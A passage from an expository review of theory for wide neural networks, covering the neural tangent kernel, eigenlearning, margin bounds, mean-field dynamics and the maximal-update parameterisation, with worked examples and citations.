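In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) study a kernel with a simple formula. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and training changes only the weights going into that layer. For inputs of length 1 separated by an angle $\alpha$, the kernel of a very wide network is $\cos\alpha\,(\pi-\alpha)/(2\pi)$. It equals 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60° apart and 0 for inputs at right angles.

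The equation for the outputs is exact for a network of any size, but it is usually hard to solve because $K$ depends on the weights, which change during training. If $K$ stayed fixed, the equation would be linear and have an explicit solution.

### Why great width fixes the kernel

A network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons shows why. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{r=1}^N a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

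where $\sigma$ is the activation function and the starting weights are independent random numbers of ordinary size, neither growing nor shrinking with $N$.

1. The derivative of the output with respect to any weight contains the factor $1/\sqrt N$. The kernel multiplies two such derivatives together and sums over the neurons, so it is an average over $N$ independent neurons. By the law of large numbers, this average hardly depends on the random draw when $N$ is large.
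2. Each weight moves in proportion to its derivative, so over the whole of training it moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$.
3. Multiplying the derivative by the movement gives a change in output of order $1/N$ per neuron. With a single training example, all these changes have the same sign, because each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error. The $N$ of them add up to a change of order 1, which is enough to fit the label.
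4. Each neuron's term in the kernel's average changes by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the kernel changes by at most that order.

With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by roughly 0.01 and changes the output by roughly 0.0001. Together the weights change the output by about 1, while the kernel barely changes. This depends on the factor $1/\sqrt N$, because with the mean-field factor of $1/N$ the weights would have to move much further to fit the same labels.

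Jacot and colleagues proved the result for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. As the hidden layers widen, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. It then stays at that limit over any fixed period of training. The proof lets the layers become infinitely wide one after another and requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLUs. However, they do not think smoothness is strictly necessary, and they used ReLUs in their experiments. In one experiment, the kernel of a network with 500 neurons per layer grew visibly within 200 training steps, while that of a network with 10,000 stayed almost the same.

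In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) extended the result to the gap between a network and its linearised version. For squared loss and a learning rate below a critical value, the outputs of the two differ by at most order $1/\sqrt N$ throughout training, with probability close to 1 over the starting weights. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps, and found that the kernel's drift shrank with width at a rate closer to $1/N$, faster than the theorem guarantees.

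These results identify the exact fit that training reaches. Let $\mathbf K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $k(x)$ the list of kernel values between $x$ and each training input, $y$ the labels, and $f_0$ the network's output before training. When training has converged,

$$f(x) = k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y \;+\; \Big(f_0(x) - k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}f_0(X)\Big),$$

where $f_0(X)$ lists the starting outputs on the training inputs. The first term is kernel regression. The second is left over from the random starting outputs and averages to zero over many random starts. In terms of weights, the linearised network ends at the exact fit closest to where it started, just as gradient descent from (0, 0) in the two-weight example ended at the shortest exact fit.

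Test error depends on inputs outside the training set, so matching the kernel method on the training examples is not enough. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a theorem by Lai and colleagues that covers every input, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a suitable random initialisation. If the network is wide enough, its outputs on all inputs and its test error stay as close as desired to those of the kernel method throughout training. Adding more neurons then barely changes the outputs or the test error. This explains how a network can keep growing without its test error rising, but not why the error would keep falling.

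### Which functions training fits first

Any kernel of this kind can be broken down into eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x').$$

The eigenfunctions, also called modes, are uncorrelated over the distribution of inputs, and each has a mean square of 1. A function of the input, such as the correct label, can be written as a sum of modes with coefficients $v_i$. For inputs spread evenly around a circle and a kernel that depends only on the angle between them, the modes are sines and cosines.

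Suppose the network's current error is a multiple of one eigenfunction, $f(x)-y(x) = c\,\phi_i(x)$. With many training examples, the average of $K(x,x_j)\phi_i(x_j)$ over the examples is close to $\lambda_i\phi_i(x)$. The equation for the outputs then reduces to $dc/dt = -\lambda_i c$, so the error shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. Errors along different eigenfunctions shrink independently, and those along eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues shrink faster.

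Error can shrink at very different rates along different eigenfunctions of the kernel. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction is almost constant across images. Error along it halves in about 15 units of training time, while error along the second takes about 640. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to learn only the second eigenfunction. The wider networks followed the predicted exponential curve more closely.

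This gives a reason to stop training early. Eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues often vary rapidly, and noise in the labels tends to show up in them. If training stops before the network fits these functions, the network will have learned most of the smooth pattern and little of the noise.

### How many examples each function needs

The decay rates describe training time. To predict test error, we also need to know how much of each eigenfunction $n$ examples can pin down. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, express this through a quantity called learnability. If the target is a single eigenfunction $\phi_i$, its learnability $L_i$ is the average share of $\phi_i$ that appears in the fitted function, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The formulas are

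$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \sum_i L_i + \frac{\text{ridge}}{\kappa} = n.$$

The ridge, an optional penalty on large solutions, is zero when the model fits the data exactly. Kernel regression learns most of an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is well above the threshold $\kappa$ and little of one whose eigenvalue is well below it. Adding data lowers $\kappa$, so the regression can learn more eigenfunctions.

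Without a ridge, the learnabilities provably sum to exactly $n$, so each example adds one unit to the total divided among the eigenfunctions. Kernel regression maps a target function to a fitted function, and the fitted functions form an $n$-dimensional space. Refitting a function already in that space returns it unchanged, so the map is a projection. The learnabilities are the projection's diagonal entries, and the diagonal entries of a projection sum to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which here is $n$.

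Suppose that a kernel has 10 modes with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 modes with eigenvalue 0.001, and that there are 50 examples and no ridge. Then $\kappa$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{10}{1+\kappa} + \frac{1{,}000\times 0.001}{0.001+\kappa} = 50,$$

which gives $\kappa\approx 0.024$. Each large mode has a learnability of $1/1.024$, or about 98%, and each small mode about 4%. The large modes take up 9.8 of the 50 units, and the small ones share the other 40.2. It would take only about 6 examples to learn half of each large mode, but about 510 to learn half of each small one.

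The mean squared error on new data, averaged over training sets, is

$$E = \frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\left(\sum_i (1-L_i)^2v_i^2 + \varepsilon^2\right),$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. In the example, the factor in front is about 1.29. Scale the target so that always predicting zero would give an error of 1, and leave out noise for the moment. If the target is made up entirely of large modes, the error is about 0.0007. If it is made up entirely of small modes, the error is about 1.19, so the 50 examples do more harm than good. Kernel regression mistakes the unfamiliar pattern for combinations of modes it learns more easily.

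The formula also shows how a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. With a target made of large modes and noise of variance 0.1, the test error is about 0.13, of which 0.1 is unavoidable noise in the test labels. The model fits all the noise in its training labels, but most of that noise is spread across the 1,000 small modes, where it adds little error to predictions on new inputs.

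No kernel can learn every function well, because raising the learnability of some functions lowers that of others. Simon, Dickens and colleagues use this to show that the NTK of a fully connected network cannot efficiently learn some simple rules. One example is the parity rule, which determines whether the number of ones in a string of $d$ bits is odd or even. For odd $d$, this rule has the smallest eigenvalue among $2^{d-1}$ eigenfunctions whose learnabilities sum to at most $n$, the number of training examples, so its learnability is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. Reducing the error from 1 to 0.25 requires a learnability of at least one half, which for 21 bits means at least 524,288 examples.

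### Checking the formula against measured errors

Simon, Dickens and colleagues derive the learnability formulas for test error but do not fully prove them. They assume that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables, which is not literally true of images. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, had already derived an equivalent formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is also not fully rigorous. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well the result holds on real data.

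Canatar and colleagues used the NTK of a two-layer network to tell MNIST zeros from ones and eights from nines. The predicted errors closely matched the measured errors at every sample size. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs, but error fell faster on zeros and ones because the first few eigenfunctions account for more of that target, a property that Canatar and colleagues call task-model alignment. Predictions were just as close on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a different kernel, which measures similarity by the distance between images. Its eigenvalues were again similar on the two datasets, but MNIST labels were better aligned with its leading eigenfunctions. Alignment can therefore explain why the same method makes more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

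These experiments tested the formula on kernel regression itself. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also trained real networks, with four hidden layers of 500 ReLUs, on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula predicted the networks' errors well, and on one task it remained accurate for networks only 20 neurons wide. The team did not test larger convolutional networks, partly because the kernels require heavy computation. For evidence at that scale, they cite Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), who found excellent agreement between similar equations and kernel regression on CIFAR-100, using kernels computed from residual networks (deep convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers). That result supports the formula on a harder dataset, but only for kernel regression, not for residual networks trained in the usual way.

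The formula is also limited in practice because it requires the coefficients $v_i$ of the true target, which researchers estimate from a large labelled sample. Someone with such a sample could measure the test error on part of it. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining an error than for certifying one, while the opposite is true of a PAC-Bayes bound computed with a data-dependent prior. Wei and colleagues also derived an estimate that needs only the training data. The review by Simon and colleagues (2026) cites work by Karkada and colleagues (2025) that applies the eigenfunction analysis to realistic data to explain why models tend to learn simple functions that generalise.

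The same equations account for the deep bootstrap, an effect that Nakkiran and colleagues observed and named in ordinary networks. Networks trained for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes have nearly the same test error until the network with less data has no training errors left to correct. Stopping kernel training at time $t$ has much the same effect as a ridge of $n/t$. Early in training, this makes $\kappa$ about $1/t$ whatever the number of examples, so extra data barely change the test error. Later, $\kappa$ reaches the lowest value the dataset allows, and only more data can reduce it further. Simon, Dickens and colleagues found the same pattern of curves in a residual network on CIFAR-10 and in kernel regression on MNIST. The resemblance suggests a shared mechanism but does not show that the residual network had a fixed kernel.

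### A bound that depends on the labels

Zhang and colleagues found that networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones. Arora and colleagues explain both this delay and the difference in generalisation with one kernel matrix, $H$, which has the entry $\cos\alpha\,(\pi-\alpha)/2\pi$ for each pair of training inputs at angle $\alpha$. In their very wide network, the error along each eigenvector of $H$ shrinks faster for larger eigenvalues. On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Random labels spread over all the eigenvectors, including those that take longest to fit.

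Their bound on the error of the trained network is, in its informal version,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}, \qquad\text{where}\quad y^\top H^{-1}y = \sum_i \frac{(u_i\cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $H$. The number of neurons does not appear. The expression comes from the distance that the weights must travel to fit the labels, which is short when the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Take 10,000 examples labelled +1 or −1. If the labels lie entirely along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1,000, the bound is 0.045. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, the bound is 2, which is vacuous because always predicting zero gives an average absolute error of 1.

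The bound is always vacuous for random labels. If a coin toss decides each label, the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the sum of all the $1/\lambda_i$. The diagonal entries of $H$ are all 1/2, so its eigenvalues average 1/2 and their reciprocals average at least 2. The sum is therefore at least $2n$, which makes the bound about 2 or higher for any number of examples.

Like the PAC-Bayes bounds of Dziugaite and Roy, this bound separates real labels from random ones, but it can be calculated from the data before training begins. Its weakness is that the proofs require extremely wide networks. In the convergence theorem that Arora and colleagues build on, the required number of neurons grows as $n^6$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is $10^{18}$ before any other factors. Smaller networks may well behave the same way, but the theorem does not cover them.

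### Assumptions, and where training is nearly linear

Most of the results above rest on the following conditions.

- The network is very wide for the amount of data. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearised version grew with the size of the dataset, so a network that is wide enough for 1,000 examples may be too narrow for a million.
- The output is scaled by $1/\sqrt N$, with starting weights of ordinary size, or the network has an equivalent initialisation and learning rate.
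- The learning rate is small. The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires it to be below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where the two eigenvalues are the smallest and largest of the kernel matrix on the training data.
- The loss is usually the squared error. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, keeps pushing some outputs upwards without limit, and Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation could become much worse late in training.
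- The depth stays fixed while the width grows. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that if the depth then also goes to infinity, the predictions of the standard kernel stop depending on the data. They show that limiting the growth of depth and stopping training at a suitable time can prevent this.

Researchers often call training under these conditions lazy, because the network's internal representations hardly change. St-Arnaud and colleagues object to the label because, in their experiments, the change in each hidden neuron's activation shrank towards zero as the network widened, but the combined size of the changes across the layer did not. Both descriptions can be correct. In a layer of $N$ neurons, changes of size $1/\sqrt N$ have a combined length of about 1, which is enough to alter the output. The activations have a combined length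 of about $\sqrt N$, so the change still goes to zero as a proportion of the representation.

Some networks of realistic design train almost linearly. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using SGD with momentum and squared loss. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linearised version throughout training. However, the network was unusually wide, and they chose the learning rate to suit the theory. Simon and colleagues conclude that linearised networks miss the feature learning seen in ordinary networks and often overestimate how many examples ordinary networks need.

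Fine-tuning of language models may be a more common case. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrow task after it has learned from a large body of text. According to Simon and colleagues, recent evidence from Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) suggests that the model stays close to linear in its weights during this stage. The expansion is then around the pretrained weights instead of random ones, so the kernel is built from gradients that reflect what the model learned from the text. A kernel description of fine-tuning can therefore be accurate even if the model's representations changed a great deal during pretraining.

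## Mean-field theory: wide networks whose neurons move

Mean-field theory describes very wide networks whose neurons change substantially during training. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field calculation replaces the separate forces between particles with one average force. The theory treats neurons as the particles, and each neuron affects the others only through the network's overall output.

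Researchers also use "mean-field theory" for the study of how signals behave in deep random networks before training. Poole and colleagues and Schoenholz and colleagues studied how the size of a signal, and the similarity between the signals from two inputs, change from layer to layer. Small changes compound quickly, so if each layer multiplies the gradient by 1.1, a hundred layers multiply it by almost 14,000, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to less than a thirty-thousandth of its size. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) note that essentially the only way for very wide networks with more than two layers and independent random weights to avoid both problems is to make the variance of the starting weights inversely proportional to the width of the previous layer. This work helps engineers choose starting weights, but it does not describe training,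 which is the subject of the rest of this section.

### The equation for a population of neurons

The basic model is a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons whose output is the average of their contributions:

$$f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Let $\theta_i = (a_i, w_i)$ be the $D$ weights of neuron $i$. Swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged, so the output depends only on how the neurons are distributed over the possible values of $\theta$. If $\rho$ is that distribution, the output is the average of $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ over neurons drawn from $\rho$. An infinitely wide network can have a smooth distribution, like the density of a gas.

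Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derive an equation for how this distribution changes under SGD. Multiplying out the mean squared error gives

$$R = \mathbb E[y^2] + \frac2N\sum_i V(\theta_i) + \frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}U(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

where $V(\theta) = -\mathbb E[y\,a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)]$ is low when a neuron's output matches the labels, and $U(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb E[a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,a'\sigma(w'\cdot x)]$ is high when two neurons have similar outputs. The error is therefore lowest when the neurons match the labels without duplicating one another. The evolution equation follows in three steps.

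1. The gradient of $R$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $\frac2N\nabla\Psi(\theta_i;\rho)$, where $\Psi(\theta;\rho) = V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta')$.
2. The factor $1/N$ would make wider networks train more slowly, so the learning rate is $N$ times larger to cancel it. With a suitable unit of time, each neuron then moves with velocity $-\nabla\Psi(\theta_i;\rho)$.
3. Training neither adds nor removes neurons. The density at a point can change only because neurons flow in or out, as in a fluid.

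Together these steps give

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)\big).$$

Here $\nabla\cdot$ is the divergence, which measures net flow away from a point. Substituting the definitions of $V$ and $U$ gives $\Psi(\theta;\rho) = -\mathbb E\big[(y-f(x))\,a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big]$. $\Psi$ is low when a neuron's output correlates with the network's remaining error, $y-f(x)$. Neurons move to lower $\Psi$, and so towards settings that would reduce the error. As the error changes, so does $\Psi$.

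The number of neurons does not appear in the equation, so once a network is wide enough to follow it, adding neurons barely changes training. This helps to explain why extra width need not hurt. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen prove that the equation is accurate when $N$ is much larger than $D$, the learning rate is much smaller than $1/D$ and the training time is limited. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) removes the requirement that $N$ exceed $D$ and allows output weights of any size.

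### Movement of the weights and the scale of the output

The difference from the NTK limit comes from the factor in front of the sum. In the earlier example of 10,000 neurons with the NTK factor of $1/\sqrt N$, each weight moved by only about 0.01. With the mean-field factor of $1/N$, each weight has to move by about 1 to have the same effect on the output, so what each neuron computes changes noticeably during training.

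Chizat and his co-authors show that lazy training comes from a large output scale, not from width itself. Suppose we subtract the initial output of any smooth model, so that training starts from zero, and multiply the result by a large number $\alpha$. Weight changes of order $1/\alpha$ are then enough to fit the labels, and the model is almost linear in its weights over such short distances. A two-layer network with the factor $1/\sqrt N$ is a mean-field network multiplied by $\alpha=\sqrt N$, so widening it also raises its output scale. The 2023 paper *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* uses the same scale to study delayed generalisation.

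Chizat and colleagues first tested the effect on synthetic data with 100-dimensional inputs, labelled by a network with three hidden neurons. As they widened the trained network, its test loss stayed close to zero with the factor $1/N$ but was high with $1/\sqrt N$. They then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with output scales from 1 to 10 million. Test accuracy fell sharply as the scale rose, then levelled off. Finally, they compared ordinary training with nearly linear training in networks seven or eight times wider than usual.

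| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Linear method on random features | not reported | 84.2% |

The gap of about 34 points for the ResNet overstates the benefit of moving neurons. The linearised networks did not fit their training data, because some directions in the linear problem train extremely slowly. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, and the random-feature method in the table reached 84.2% without learning features. The experiment still shows that these standard networks, trained in the usual way, were far from the lazy regime.

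The two regimes can also occur in sequence. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that, for a suitable starting scale, the mean-field equation reduces to kernel regression over short times and departs from it later.

### When gradient descent reaches a global minimum

The mean squared error is a convex function of $\rho$, so it would have no bad local minima if training could change $\rho$ in any way. But gradient descent can only move neurons continuously. If the neurons form two separate clusters, for instance, no small step can transfer a neuron from one cluster to the other. Training can therefore stop at a suboptimal distribution, so proofs of global convergence need further conditions.

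Mei, Montanari and Nguyen add weight decay and random noise to each SGD step. The noise spreads the neurons out, so no region of weight space stays empty. They also assume bounded labels, a smooth and bounded activation function, and a starting distribution with a density. From any such start, the distribution of neurons converges to the same limit. With little enough noise, a wide enough network comes as close as desired to the lowest error possible with that amount of weight decay. The training time does not depend on $N$, but it can grow exponentially with $D$. The number of neurons the theorem requires grows exponentially with the training time.

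Without noise, they prove convergence only for particular tasks. One is telling apart points from two Gaussian distributions with the same centre but different spreads. SGD gets close to the lowest possible error on this task with a number of examples proportional to the input dimension and independent of the width. The theorem requires an activation function that never decreases. With one that dips before rising, a network of 800 neurons reached either a low or a high error depending on the size of its starting weights, and the equation predicted both outcomes.

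Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove a general result without noise. It has four main conditions:

- the loss is a convex function of the network's output;
- the contribution of each neuron is homogeneous, which means that multiplying its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant (doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron, for example, multiplies its output by four);
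- the starting neurons are spread widely enough, for example over every direction;
- the distribution of neurons converges to some limit as training continues.

Under these conditions, the limit is a global minimum. At a global minimum $\Psi$ is nowhere negative, but at any worse distribution it is negative in some direction. For ReLU neurons, doubling the weights in that direction makes $\Psi$ four times as negative, so gradient descent keeps enlarging any neuron that points that way. The starting neurons cover every direction, so at least one points that way, and its growth moves the network away from the worse distribution. The theorem does not give the number of neurons or the training time needed.

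*Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) also bases its convergence result on homogeneity. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that homogeneity depends on output weights that can grow without limit, whereas the earlier bounds on the equation's accuracy assumed bounded neurons.

None of these theorems explains by itself why a network generalises. What they show about generalisation depends on which data $R$ averages over. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen assume that SGD never reuses an example, so $R$ is the error on new data and reducing it is the same as generalising. But this requires a fresh example for every step, so the analysis doesn't address how a network can fit a small training set exactly and still predict well. If $R$ instead averages over a fixed training set, a global minimum is only the lowest possible training loss. A wide enough ReLU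 network can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so converging to a global minimum would mean fitting random labels perfectly too, with test error at chance level.

### The solution with the largest margin

To explain generalisation, the theory has to identify which of the possible exact fits training reaches. Chizat and Bach do this for classification with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

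An example's margin is $yf(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2, and the weights then grow until the output is ten times larger. Their losses are now about $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-20}$, so the first is some 22,000 times larger. From then on, nearly all the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that a linear classifier trained in this way approaches the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible for weights of a given length. It does so very slowly, which may be why training can continue to help long after the training error has reached zero.

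*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) shows that the result of gradient descent depends on which layers are trained.

- If both layers are trained, the network approaches the largest margin for a given total size of its neurons, where the size of a ReLU neuron is essentially $|a|$ times the length of $w$. This limit on total size favours functions that need only a few distinct neurons.
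- If only the output layer is trained, the network approaches the largest margin for a kernel method. The kernel is fixed by the random first layer, and the boundary between the classes is smooth.

This matters when only a few directions in the input determine the class. Let $R$ now be the maximum length of an input, and let $\Delta_r$ be the distance between the two classes after projection onto the $r$ directions that separate them best. For the solution reached by training both layers, the main term of the bound on test error is

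$$\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{R}{\Delta_r}\right)^{(r+3)/(2-\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ can be any small positive number and $C$ depends only on $r$ and $\epsilon$. The full input dimension $d$ is not in the exponent. If two directions matter and the ratio is 10, the factor after $C/\sqrt n$ is a little over 300 for any $d$. For training only the output layer, the same bound holds only with $r=d$. With 20 input dimensions and the same ratio, the factor is then more than 300 billion.

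A larger upper bound does not prove a larger error, so Chizat and Bach also ran experiments. They placed nine clusters of points on a two-dimensional grid, gave each cluster a random class and added further coordinates that carried no information about the class. With 1,000 ReLU neurons, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer. The error still depended on the dimension, because adding coordinates makes the input vectors longer and so raises $R$.

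This bound passes the random-label test because it depends on the distance between the classes. With random labels, two nearly identical inputs can belong to opposite classes, so no positive distance separates the classes across the whole distribution and the theorem gives no guarantee. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover networks that fit noisy labels and still predict well.

The link between training and this solution is only partly proved. Chizat and Bach assume, without proving it, that the direction of the neurons' distribution and the relative weight of each example in the gradient both converge. Their main theorem covers squared ReLUs, while their result for ordinary ReLUs needs an assumption they call too strong. Their analysis also doesn't establish how long training must run. In one experiment with very large starting weights, the network first approached the largest-margin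 solution for its NTK, and later the one for moving neurons. A network stopped early could therefore end at a solution that the theorem does not describe.

### Learning first and overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and each label is a function of the input's position along one hidden direction, plus noise. The ratio of training examples to first-layer weights stays fixed as the network grows. Their main example has about 3.3 first-layer weights per training example, enough for the network to fit the noise.

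If the output weights $a_i$ start at an ordinary size, training has three stages, which lie further apart in wider networks.

| Training time | Average size of output weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Falls | Falls with the training error |
| Between 1 and $N$ | Grows, but stays well below $\sqrt N$ | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
| Order $N$ and later | Order $\sqrt N$ | Falls to zero | Rises |

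The delay occurs because noise is harder to fit than the pattern. A network can represent the pattern with output weights of order 1, but a theorem by Bartlett implies that fitting the noise requires an average output weight of order $\sqrt N$, or around 100 for a network with 10,000 neurons. The weights grow slowly, so the network learns the hidden direction long before it can fit the noise. When the weights become large enough, the neurons also turn away from the hidden direction, and the test error rises towards that of a kernel method. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

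If the output weights instead start at order $\sqrt N$, as in the lazy regime, the network has the capacity to fit noise much earlier. It quickly learns the best linear approximation to the pattern. The first-layer weights then move a long way, but not towards the hidden direction, so the test error stops improving.

These results support stopping training early, since the best test error comes at the end of the first stage. They also imply that, at a fixed ratio of examples to weights, a network ten times wider starts to overfit roughly ten times later. They do not explain why some networks predict well after fitting noisy data exactly, because in this model an exact fit makes the predictions worse. The delay is also not always long. Zhang and colleagues found that random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, although they mostly used deeper networks trained on images,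 which this calculation does not cover.

Most of the evidence for the three stages is not rigorous. Montanari and Urbani use dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics, and replace the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations. Their predictions closely match simulations of real two-layer networks trained by SGD. They also prove, without the Gaussian approximation, that the generalisation gap stays small for training times well below $N^{1/4}$. This bound is 10 for a network of 10,000 neurons, whereas in the approximate theory overfitting starts at a time of order 10,000.

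### Deep networks and the maximal-update parameterisation

If every layer of a deeper network averages over its neurons with a factor of $1/N$ and has independent random weights centred on zero, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the signal beyond the first layer vanishes as the width grows. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) identifies conditions under which such networks still learn features in every layer after the first gradient step.

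Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, looked for better scalings by considering all the ways in which a layer's multiplier, starting weights and learning rate can vary as powers of the width. They divided the usable choices into those that give a kernel method in the infinite-width limit and those that allow features to change. The standard parameterisation is in the kernel group. They recommend the maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, in which the features of every layer change as much as they can without growing uncontrollably as the network widens.

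In a hidden layer with $N$ inputs and $N$ outputs, each output neuron adds up $N$ activations multiplied by weights. The starting weights have random signs and a typical size of $1/\sqrt N$, so most of the terms cancel and the sum is about 1. A gradient update lines up with the activations that produced it, so its $N$ terms tend to have the same sign, and a change of only $1/N$ in each weight also changes the sum by about 1. With 10,000 neurons, the starting weights are about 0.01 and the changes about 0.0001. Each weight changes by 1%, but the layer's output changes by as much as its original size. If the changes shrank faster than $1/N$, the features would stop moving in wide networks, as they do in the NTK limit, and if they shrank more slowly, the features would grow without bound as the network widened.

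With μP, settings tuned on a small network can be reused on a large one, which avoids repeated training runs of the large network. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tune large networks this way in *Tensor Programs V*. For Adam, a common variant of SGD whose steps are about the same size for every weight, μP makes the learning rate of the hidden layers proportional to $1/N$, so a network 32 times wider uses a rate 32 times smaller in those layers. After this correction, networks of different widths train similarly, so the best base learning rate should approach a fixed value as the width grows. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the infinite-width limits to adaptive optimisers such as Adam and to a very broad range of architectures.

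This is a success for the theory of training more than for the theory of generalisation. The derivation of μP concerns the sizes of activations and updates, and does not depend on whether the labels are true or random. Engineers can use μP to keep training stable as a network grows, but it does not bound test error or show that the learned features will be useful on new data. Yang and Hu's experiments on word representations and on learning from a few examples suggest that μP captures useful feature learning, but they cover particular tasks, and the scaling itself does not guarantee this result.

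Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, describe deep networks using kernels that change during training. For each layer, one kernel compares the activations for every pair of examples at every pair of times, and another compares the gradients. The equations are self-consistent, meaning that the kernels determine how the neurons behave and the neurons' average behaviour must reproduce those kernels. This replaces the individual weights with a smaller set of averages, but with 1,000 examples and 1,000 time steps, a single kernel for one layer still has $10^{12}$ entries.

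### Assumptions and the quantities that remain hard to compute

The results for two-layer networks rest on several idealisations, though not every theorem needs all of them.

- The network is infinitely wide, or wide enough for the training time. In the bound of Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, the error of the approximation can grow exponentially with time.
- The learning rate is very small, so that training follows a smooth path.
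- The starting neurons are independent draws from one distribution, and global convergence without noise also requires them to be widely spread.
- Each example is used only once, or the training set is fixed and the results concern the training loss unless a further argument links it to new data.
- The activation function is smooth, bounded or homogeneous, depending on the theorem. Ordinary ReLUs often need separate treatment.

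Even when these assumptions hold, the evolution equation is usually too hard to solve. The distribution $\rho$ has as many dimensions as a neuron has weights, and a grid with ten points along each of 20 dimensions would have $10^{20}$ cells. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen could solve the equation for the two Gaussian clouds because the problem looks the same from every direction, so they only had to track the length of each neuron's weight vector. Images have no such symmetry, so for a realistic task the theory rarely gives the number of neurons needed, the time to convergence or the final test error. The NTK has an explicit formula for the trained network and an accurate, though not fully proved, formula for its average test error, but no comparably general formula exists for networks whose neurons move.

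## Double descent: test error that falls again after a perfect fit

Researchers can measure a network's test error even when no formula predicts it. Some measurements show double descent, in which the error first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold and falls again.

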